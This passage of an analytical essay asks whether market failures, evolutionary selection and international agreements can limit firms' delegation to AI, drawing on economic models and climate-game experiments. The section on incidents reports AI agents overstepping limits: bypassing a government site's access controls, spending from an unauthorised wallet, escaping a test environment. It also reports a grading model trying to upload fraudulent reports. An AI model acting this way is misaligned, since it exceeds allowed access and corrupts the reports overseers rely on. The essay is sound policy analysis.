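Other results depend on foresight. Tan's players race for a future prize because each expects the other to take it. Selection cannot favour a firm for a prize it has not yet won, and it cannot act after a catastrophe that leaves no competitors to select among. It can favour delegation only through gains that firms collect along the way, such as lower costs, faster service and new contracts. Foresight can speed up a race when competitors fear losing it, but stable restraint in the RAND model and in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on foresight.

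The losses no longer cancel out if the competitor that delegates suffers more than the others, whether or not competitors calculate. In the RAND example, a private loss of more than 20 would deter a calculating country from accelerating, even if its rival was already accelerating. Under selection, the loss would have to exceed 40, because without it the accelerating country would be 40 ahead of its rival.

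## Whether failures at single firms would correct delegation in time

A competitor may suffer a private loss of this kind without anyone imposing it. If a bank's software approves bad loans, the bank loses money and customers, and a rival that kept its human reviewers can take that business. Such losses would then limit delegation, as injuries limit fighting among animals when they harm the fighter enough.

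### The case that the market favours control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations in charge throughout. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". In their view, firms will always be tempted to let AI run tasks from end to end, but the risks of doing so will "act as a natural check against ceding too much control".

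The argument depends on firms being able to control AI without losing much of its benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a person approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the reviewer ends up approving everything, or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. That is a large concession to the pessimists, but firms have many options between checking everything and checking nothing. A firm can audit a system before using it, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, give it access only to the data its task requires, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops it when some measure passes a limit. These measures might let a firm keep most of the speed of AI and avoid most of the failures.

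They also expect that there will be time to learn. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. Where errors are dangerous, firms can expand only as fast as each stage proves safe, and self-driving cars have taken more than two decades. If AI spreads at that pace, other firms can learn from one firm's failure before they have committed themselves. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that he would not expect even self-improving AI to break these patterns.

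Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is self-driving cars, where they believe poor safety caused commercial failures. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, has the best safety outcomes and is ahead in the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave open how that will turn out. But four companies are a small sample, and Cruise, the clearest case, fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence. The example is therefore good evidence that a market with an active regulator punishes carelessness, but weaker evidence that customers would have done so without one.

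Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets are enough everywhere. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed at the expense of safety because other people suffered the harm, and those races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety too. People can trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to users. Narayanan and Kapoor compare competition between countries to nuclear power, which never had an arms race because accidents mostly harm the country that has them. They leave out military AI, where the pressure from rivals may be strongest.

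They also name two cases in which a single firm's failure would come too late to correct anything. One company's AI might control so much that the company would "take down civilization with it" before going out of business, or an AI agent might escape from a small firm and copy itself.

A later essay by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), puts less weight on the market. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They want serious institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Unlike market correction, resilience limits the damage from a failure, so that a society can learn from more of the failures that happen.

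*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough if the AI does not share its users' aims. If the reply is right about speed, firms may commit to delegation before they have learned from early failures.

### Separate failures and shared failures

Whether failures at single firms would correct delegation in time depends largely on who suffers when delegation goes wrong. Suppose, for example, that firms that delegate start with 1% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while careful firms stay the same size.

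In the first version, each delegating firm has a 15% chance every year of a failure that closes it and harms nobody else. Delegators as a group then change by a factor of 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 a year, so they gradually disappear. Any failure rate above 9.1% has this effect.

In the second version, any failure ends everything for everyone, including the careful firms. The yearly chance of a failure is 4% times the delegators' share of the market, so it rises from 0.04% at the start to almost 4% once nearly every firm delegates.

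| Year | Delegators' share if failures are separate | Delegators' share if failure is shared | Chance that the whole survives if failure is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 10% | 96% |
| 50 | 0.04% | 54% | 73% |
| 75 | 0.007% | 93% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.001% | 99% | 12% |

Separate failures are far more frequent than the shared one, and only they protect the market, because they spare the careful firms. After 25 years, an observer would most likely have seen the practice grow tenfold without any failure, and might take that record as proof of safety.

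The second version is closer to deterioration than to evolutionary suicide, because the danger rises smoothly with the delegators' share and there is no viability boundary. A market of only delegators would last 25 years on average.

Real delegation would probably bring both shared and separate failures. If delegators face the shared danger and also a 5% yearly chance of failing separately, they grow by 4.5% a year instead of 10%. They reach half of the market in 104 years instead of 48, and the chance that the whole market survives its first century rises from 12% to 59%. So even when separate failures are too rare to stop a practice, they can slow it enough to give people several more decades to notice the shared danger.

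Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind another kind of firm, one that delegates but monitors its systems. If such a firm grows by 8% a year and has a 2% annual chance of failing, firms of this type together grow by about 5.8% a year. They easily outgrow both the careful firms and the full delegators with a 15% failure rate, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But if the full delegators' failure rate is below 3.8%, full delegators grow fastest, however large the danger shared by all firms is.

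As AI systems become more reliable at everyday work, ordinary failures become rarer, and firms lose much of their commercial reason to pay for monitoring. But the shared danger may not have fallen as much, or at all.

Copying can also prevent the correction if firms imitate a rival before its mistakes become visible. In the first version, 100 delegating firms shrink to the equivalent of 93.5 in a year. If seven careful firms of the same size copy them during that year, delegation still spreads, even though the average delegating firm closes within seven years.

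Firms that rent the same AI system share its faults, so they may fail at the same moment. Suppose such a failure closes every delegating firm but no careful one. If it comes in year 7, delegators hold about 2% of the market, so the economy loses little and the remaining firms learn a lot. If it comes in year 50, delegators hold more than half. A shared fault is therefore most dangerous if it is rare enough to stay hidden until many firms depend on the system.

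### Whether delegation has a point of no return

A firm that harms people loses business for it only if those people can take their money elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose that power without any AI system rebelling.

Institutions serve people partly because people force them to, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people's work and spending. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has been about 60% of it for more than a century. A company that wants to grow has to sell people something they want, and a government funded by taxes on their work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that although governments have done terrible things to their people, societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually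 collapsed because they still depended on people.

AI could remove that need in stages. As competition pushes firms to hand authority to AI, income moves from workers to the owners of AI, so people buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Strikes also do little harm to companies with few employees. The companies that gain can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to restore people's position through politics. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, sometimes before AI can do the work.

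A hypothetical example shows how this weakens market correction. Suppose a practice saves a firm 3% of its revenue but drives away a tenth of the people who buy from it. If people account for 70% of its sales, the firm loses 7% of its revenue and has good reason to stop. If they account for only 20%, with AI systems at other companies buying the rest, it loses 2% and comes out ahead. (This ignores what the firm saves by no longer serving the lost customers.) The harm to each person is the same in both cases, but the practice becomes profitable once people's share of sales falls below 30%.

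Delegation would reach a point of no return when people could no longer take back the decisions they had handed over, because they lacked the skills to do the work and the money or votes to insist on doing it. Unlike the discontinuous transitions in the biological models, this need not involve a collapse, and production might even be rising. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on dividends or a state income, but no longer decide how the economy develops. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment resembles extinction, and even then the firms that delegated may survive.

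The main objection is that the economy will go on needing people. When machines take over a task, the price of its product tends to fall, and people move to work that machines do not yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of that work to be specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. If they are right, the first step of the argument fails. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may take over both.

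Recent evidence supports the objection for now. Kapoor and colleagues report a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This shows that people were still needed for such work in 2026, but it is weak evidence about the next decade, since Kapoor and colleagues expect fast progress.

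Another objection is that institutions often serve people they do not need. Governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working, because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old. Laws and voting rights might protect everyone in the same way after AI has taken over most work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such rights have never had to survive where governments did not depend economically on their people. That is true, but it also means that nobody has observed the decline they predict. They identify a plausible way for delegation to become irreversible but do not specify how much delegation that would take.

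One test of how close an industry is to being unable to work without AI is whether its firms could still do the work for a month with the AI switched off. For a whole country, the useful figures are the share of income that comes from work and the share of spending that people control.

### When shared failures favour helpful AI

A shared failure can favour restraint if it recurs and leaves survivors, as Lo and Zhao show in their model of competing AI lineages, but not if it ends everything. A lineage here is a family of AI systems that share a design and infrastructure, so one fault can bring down all of them. OpenAI, for example, reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

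Each system in a lineage either serves people, which slows the lineage's growth somewhat, or puts all its resources into making more copies. Making people richer or healthier does not give a lineage a competitive advantage, because its rivals benefit just as much from prosperous customers. But systems need someone to restore them after a failure. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpfulness protects a lineage when its systems fail.

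Suppose that helping reduces growth by 10% in normal times and that a failure occurs in 2% of training cycles. People restore only helpful systems, and no system can restore itself, so a lineage that never helps disappears at the first failure. Over 100 cycles with two failures, a lineage that devotes 20% of its activity to helping ends up 3.6 times as large as one that devotes 5%, and about 170 times as large as one that always helps.

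In general, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)·((1 − *s*) + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one.

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each training cycle.
- *c* is the proportion of normal growth that helping costs.
- *s* measures how well people direct their help. They restore a helpful system with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, and *s* must be above one half.
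- *k* is the systems' ability to restore themselves, as a proportion of what people can do for them.

The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what a lineage can recover without that insurance, either because people restore the lineage by mistake or because it restores itself. With the numbers above, *p*/*c* is 0.2, so selection never favours more than 20% helpful activity. If *k* reaches about 0.20, selection favours none, however well people judge. Selection would therefore stop favouring helpfulness once AI systems were about a fifth as good as people at repair.

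Some helpfulness may still be too little. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow and self-serving activity makes it shrink, and that both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant. If the two are equally strong per unit of activity and there is no limit to AI's influence, people eventually decline unless half of the activity is helpful. Selection in the example supplies at most a fifth. Even if helpful activity does nine times as much good as self-serving activity does harm, at least 10% of it has to be helpful, and the thresholds become stricter:

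| | For selection to favour any helpfulness | For enough of it to let people survive |
|---|---|---|
| How often people must judge correctly, if *k* is 0.05 | more than 89% | more than 96% |
| The systems' ability to restore themselves, if people judge perfectly | less than 20% of people's | less than 10% of people's |

For values between the two columns, selection still favours AI that does some good, but the human population declines to zero. This can happen only if AI can outgrow people without their help. If AI cannot restore itself at all, people are safer, because as their numbers fall they can repair less of the AI, and the next failures shrink the AI population before it can eliminate them.

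Several things could push a lineage across these thresholds. If protecting itself through self-repair takes fewer resources than doing so through helping, selection switches abruptly to self-repair and helpfulness drops to zero. Human help is limited, so a growing AI population can also leave too little for each AI. People may also stop judging carefully, since judging takes effort and much of the benefit goes to everyone.

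People could instead punish unhelpful systems directly by allowing fewer copies of them. Lo and Zhao show that harsher punishment is not always better. In their example, people misjudge one system in ten, and honest helpfulness wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range, selfishness works better despite the penalty. Above it, helpful systems lose so many copies to mistaken punishment that faking helpfulness works better.

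Early failures can help people in this model. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with failures at different times, and people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run that ended well, five failures struck in the first human generation and slowed the growth of AI while people were still getting better at restoring it. In another, only one failure struck in that time, AI grew faster, and people declined. These failures directly reduce the AI population and leave people in charge of the repairs. Tan's smaller disasters, by contrast, do not stop a race because they leave the comparison between leader and follower unchanged.

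The model concerns AI lineages, so applying it to firms takes some interpretation. For restraint to be favoured after a failure that hit a whole industry, customers, insurers and governments would have to help the firms that had kept control of their AI and let the others close. Rescuing firms because of their size, regardless of how careful they had been, would correspond to an *s* of one half and favour no restraint. Lo and Zhao also warn that the quantities in their formula are hard to estimate, and they offer the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

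### What happened after AI agents caused harm

The public record of 2025 and 2026 includes serious failures by AI agents, but little evidence of whether the market punished the firms responsible. OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its list had grown to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

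In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning had included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it for an unauthorised payment, on the reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

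The best-documented political response followed an incident in Australia. During a test run in June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI revealed the breach in September. It said that the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it saw personal details (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*).

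It is hard to tell whether customers left OpenAI over these incidents, because such disclosures do not measure lost business. Many of the incidents also gave customers little reason to leave, because the agents were in training or under test and the victims were outsiders, such as a government agency and the owner of a wallet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to fail when the harm falls on someone other than the firm and its customers, as it did in these cases. The incidents therefore do not refute their prediction that a badly controlled product will lose buyers, but they show that a firm's agents can cause harm before the product is on sale.

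OpenAI did reduce what it delegates, at least in part. It strengthened its security, blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour. It made these changes within months, before Australia had passed any new law. This supports the optimistic case, though OpenAI may have acted out of embarrassment or fear of regulation rather than because of lost sales.

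The Australian government responded by planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). New laws from 2027 may also oblige AI companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). Such penalties would make a firm bear more of the harm its agents do to others, which is how regulation ended the earlier races over industrial safety. But emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra, and the new laws will start at least half a year after the breach. That pace is fast enough if delegation spreads over decades, as in the worked example, but not if competitors copy one another within months.

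Correction also depends on someone noticing the failure, and firms have started to delegate that task too. In the case of the hospital data, the AI model OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently flag the intrusion. In the most recent incident on the list, on 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, explains that if a scoring program misses a successful cheat, it still rewards it, which makes similar cheating more likely next time. Markets may have the same weakness. If customers punish only the failures they hear about, a firm that looks for failures and publishes them can end up worse off than one that does neither.

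A proper test of market correction would follow many firms that use AI agents, not just one that develops them. Researchers would compare firms that had suffered a public failure with similar firms that had not, and check whether, a year later, the first group had lost contracts, paid more for insurance or given its agents fewer permissions. They would also need to measure harm to outsiders, because firms might cut back only after failures that hurt their own customers. Delegation would then become safer for those customers while the danger to everyone else kept growing.

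## Whether foresight and agreement can do what selection cannot

Foresight is the largest difference between evolutionary suicide and competition to delegate to AI. In the body-size model, animals keep evolving towards larger bodies at *x* = 0.99, although the boundary is at 1. Markets correct a harmful practice only after it has hurt someone, but people can act earlier by working out that a limit lies ahead, discussing it with their rivals and binding themselves to stop short of it.

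Knowing where the boundary is doesn't remove the incentive to move towards it. Suppose the animals understood the equations and agreed to stop at a size of 0.9, where the population can persist. The selection gradient there is still about 2, so an animal that broke the agreement and grew slightly larger would leave more descendants than its neighbours. An agreement among firms or states has the same weakness, and it may have to cover the whole world.

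### One population on one planet

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) explains why competition among human groups is unlikely to produce global restraint. The paper is about the environment, but its argument applies to any loss that everyone shares.

Competition can spread careful fishing among villages that each have their own lake, but no country has its own atmosphere. Waring and colleagues write that "we have only one patch", whereas selection for restraint over a whole planet would require many civilisations, each with its own planet.

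Selection also works much faster on companies than on governments. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 states, which typically last about 250 years, and about 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. On these figures, less than one state and at least 15 million companies are replaced each year. States also have some reason to look after the resources inside their borders. Companies hold no territory, and selection favours those that acquire resources even if the harm falls elsewhere or comes later. Under selection alone, business practices would change far faster than the governments that have to restrain them.

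Rules for managing a resource usually follow the technology for exploiting it. Whaling ships came first, for example, then the decline of the whales, and then treaties that limited whaling. This order is tolerable if the decline is visible and the resource can recover. It fails at a discontinuous transition, where the collapse may be the first clear evidence of the limit.

In *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2024), Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues describe global problems of this kind as evolutionary traps, in which behaviour that was once beneficial becomes harmful. They identify 14 types, which often reinforce one another. According to *Evolution and sustainability*, the introduction to the same journal issue, many are becoming harder to reverse. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn makes a similar argument for general readers in *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) and applies it to the race to build AI.

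A trap does not have to end in extinction. Waring and colleagues doubt that humanity is in immediate danger of dying out, but they think its present way of living probably is. They point out that models of how groups evolve restraint leave out foresight, so people may solve shared problems more easily than the models predict. Countries have made global agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Paris Agreement on climate. Researchers have also tested in the laboratory how well groups can agree to avoid a shared loss.

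### Games with a shared loss

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes how six people each received €40 and paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version.

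A fair share was €20, which left each player with €20 if the group succeeded. Players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 each when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Paying was clearly worthwhile only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups reached the goal. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that a high risk increased contributions, but most groups in the experiment missed the target by a small margin, so their players paid most of the required amount and still risked losing what they had left.

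They could see one another's payments but could not make proposals or promises. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, allowed both, and varied what players knew about the danger. They recruited 400 students in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

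In half of the groups, the players knew the threshold was 150. In the others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips.

| Average per group | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips proposed | 151 | 167 |
| Chips pledged | 146 | 157 |
| Chips bought | 153 | 79 |
| Groups that avoided the loss | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

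Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed and pledged more than groups that did, but bought about half as much. Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, for half of the groups of each kind, but this had no significant effect. All ten groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss avoided the loss.

The value of one more chip explains the difference. Suppose that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who also buys 15 pays €6, gets €0.75 back and avoids a loss of €15. Breaking a promise to buy 15 would be foolish, so the other players can believe it. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that in such situations "nature herself enforces an agreement".

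If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. A €1 chip therefore benefits the group by €2 but its buyer by only €0.20. The group does best by buying 200 chips, but each member does better by leaving the buying to others. Although the danger is as large as before, it no longer gives any member enough reason to buy a chip.

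### How precisely people have to know the limit

By the same calculation, players gain from buying a chip only if they know the threshold to within about 5% either way. If the threshold lies in a range *w* chips wide, centred on 150, a €1 chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than €1 only if *w* is below about 16.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether cooperation changes abruptly at such a dividing line. They varied the width of the range and tested ten groups at each width.

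| Where the threshold could be | Value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the 150th | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded only when buying the expensive chips was in a player's own interest. A scientist who narrowed the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 would not have helped any more groups succeed.

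In reality, knowledge may improve as the danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. The game resembled Milinski's, with $40 each and ten rounds, but players could make proposals and pledges, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

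Hurlstone and colleagues counted how many groups paid at least $120. Nine of ten did so when the threshold was known, and three of ten when it was uncertain. Four of ten did so after a vague warning, which narrowed the range of possible thresholds to between $84 and $156, and seven of ten after a precise one, which narrowed it to between $108 and $132. The precise warning clearly increased payments in the second half of the game, but with so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the precise warning paid the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22 in total. Most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted the risk that the threshold was higher.

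Communication helps when people know the target. At the highest risk, about half of Milinski's groups reached the target, compared with nine of ten in the similar game with proposals and pledges. The experiments took place in different countries, so communication may not explain the whole difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that communication helped cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind but had no effect on committed free riders.

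These results suggest that arguments about AI should pay more attention to how much delegation would make a loss of control irreversible. Nobody can yet say what that amount is, let alone to within 5%. Much of the public debate is about how bad a catastrophe would be, but uncertainty about that hardly mattered in the experiments.

The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. Governments and companies can negotiate for years, inspect one another and punish cheats, which the students could not do. But a student who bought no chips made the other players less safe and took nothing else from them. A firm that breaks an agreement to hold back may also take its rivals' customers, which makes cheating more tempting than in any of these games.

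### Letting software keep the promise

Delegating to software sometimes helps people avoid a shared loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which participants played a collective-risk game like Milinski's but let a software agent make the payments. Significantly more groups reached the goal than when people played for themselves, whether participants chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own.

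The likely reason is commitment. An agent with a fixed plan keeps paying, whereas someone who plays in person may pay nothing after a round in which the others paid little. Even when participants could revise the plan between games, a bad first round discouraged them less than it discouraged people who played without agents.

The gains were very unequal, however, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves than delegate. Han and colleagues also report that delegation makes dishonesty more likely, because people prefer agents that will cheat without being explicitly told to, and language models tend to comply with dishonest requests. In other experiments, people cooperated less with software agents than with other people and were willing to exploit the agents.

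So delegation does not always weaken restraint. But the agents that helped were simple and followed choices their owners had made before the game began. A firm usually gives an AI system broad authority because it cannot or does not want to specify each decision in advance. The experiments support using software to carry out an agreement, but they give little support to the idea that systems which decide for themselves would reach one. The evidence on dishonesty suggests that some of these systems would help their owners evade an agreement.

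### What companies and governments have offered so far

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Their OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, also presents competition as a source of progress and choice. Under the proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

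The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this metric earlier in November and published the company's figures. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

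Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed because they didn't know where the threshold was. A numerical limit would address that problem by giving everyone a threshold they can see. Using a series of limits may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which groups that had to meet an interim target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final target.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit. Companies can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. It is also easy to game, and limiting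 it would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, an advance that now takes a year would take roughly two under a permanent limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown to expect, and is unsure whether the estimate applies to those companies. They might improve faster than it implies by moving their effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

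None of this yet obliges anyone to stop. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the OpenAI proposal does not name the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Kaplan's offer to collaborate does not commit Anthropic to a limit either. Both companies have made a sacrifice, though, by publishing figures that developers usually keep secret. OpenAI also states that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its test environment. This is some evidence that a company will hold back on its own after a scare. A lasting limit would be harder to keep, because the company would fall further behind for as long as its rivals carried on.

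Governments have promised even less. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, asked for national and international standards with common measurements and incident reports. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. These statements don't commit either country to anything the other could check.

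In the experiments, the groups that later failed had made the highest proposals and pledges. Public support for limits is therefore weak evidence that companies and states will observe them.

### Whether a small number of competitors is enough

One reason for hope is that very few companies and states can build the most advanced AI, and everyone knows who they are. An agreement is less fragile when it has fewer parties. In the 20 groups that knew the threshold, only two of 200 players bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, but each of them caused a group to fail. Suppose that each party to an agreement has a 1% chance of breaking it and that one breach is enough to cause a catastrophe. An agreement among 200 parties would then fail 87% of the time, and one among five parties only 5% of the time. But if each of the five had a 1% chance of breaking the agreement at each of 20 successive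 decisions, it would fail 63% of the time. Even a small group therefore needs to notice a breach and respond before it causes a catastrophe.

Restraint can also be stable without outside enforcement. In the RAND model, this happens when the shared harm is large enough and each country expects the other to hold back. Inspections could support that expectation, and they would be easier with few competitors.

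One reason for pessimism is that having fewer competitors doesn't change what each one gains by defecting. With five players instead of ten, each would still lose the full €15 in a catastrophe, and a €1 chip would still return only €0.20 to its buyer if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The number of competitors may also grow if the cost of building advanced AI falls.

Another problem is that agreeing on a limit when the real threshold is unknown shows everyone where to stop but gives them no new reason to do so. When players knew that disaster would follow at 149 chips but not at 150, the danger itself made them keep their promises. But people would probably set a perplexity limit well short of the real danger, so a company that went slightly past it would usually gain an advantage over its rivals without causing a disaster.

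Treaties have supplied that reason before. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside it, so that countries benefited from joining as long as others joined. MARPOL, an agreement on oil pollution from tankers, used technical standards that became more worthwhile as more countries adopted them. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a penalty of just over €0.95 for each chip a player failed to buy would make buying the better choice whatever the others did, even if the threshold was unknown. The equivalent for AI might be for governments to deny contracts, computer chips or market access to any developer that exceeded the limit or refused inspection.

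The pessimistic reading fits the present situation better, because the threshold is unknown and no agreement carries a penalty. But people can introduce a penalty without knowing where the threshold is. They would need a measure that developers cannot easily game, an inspector with access to the developers' systems, and enough governments willing to enforce the penalty against their own companies.
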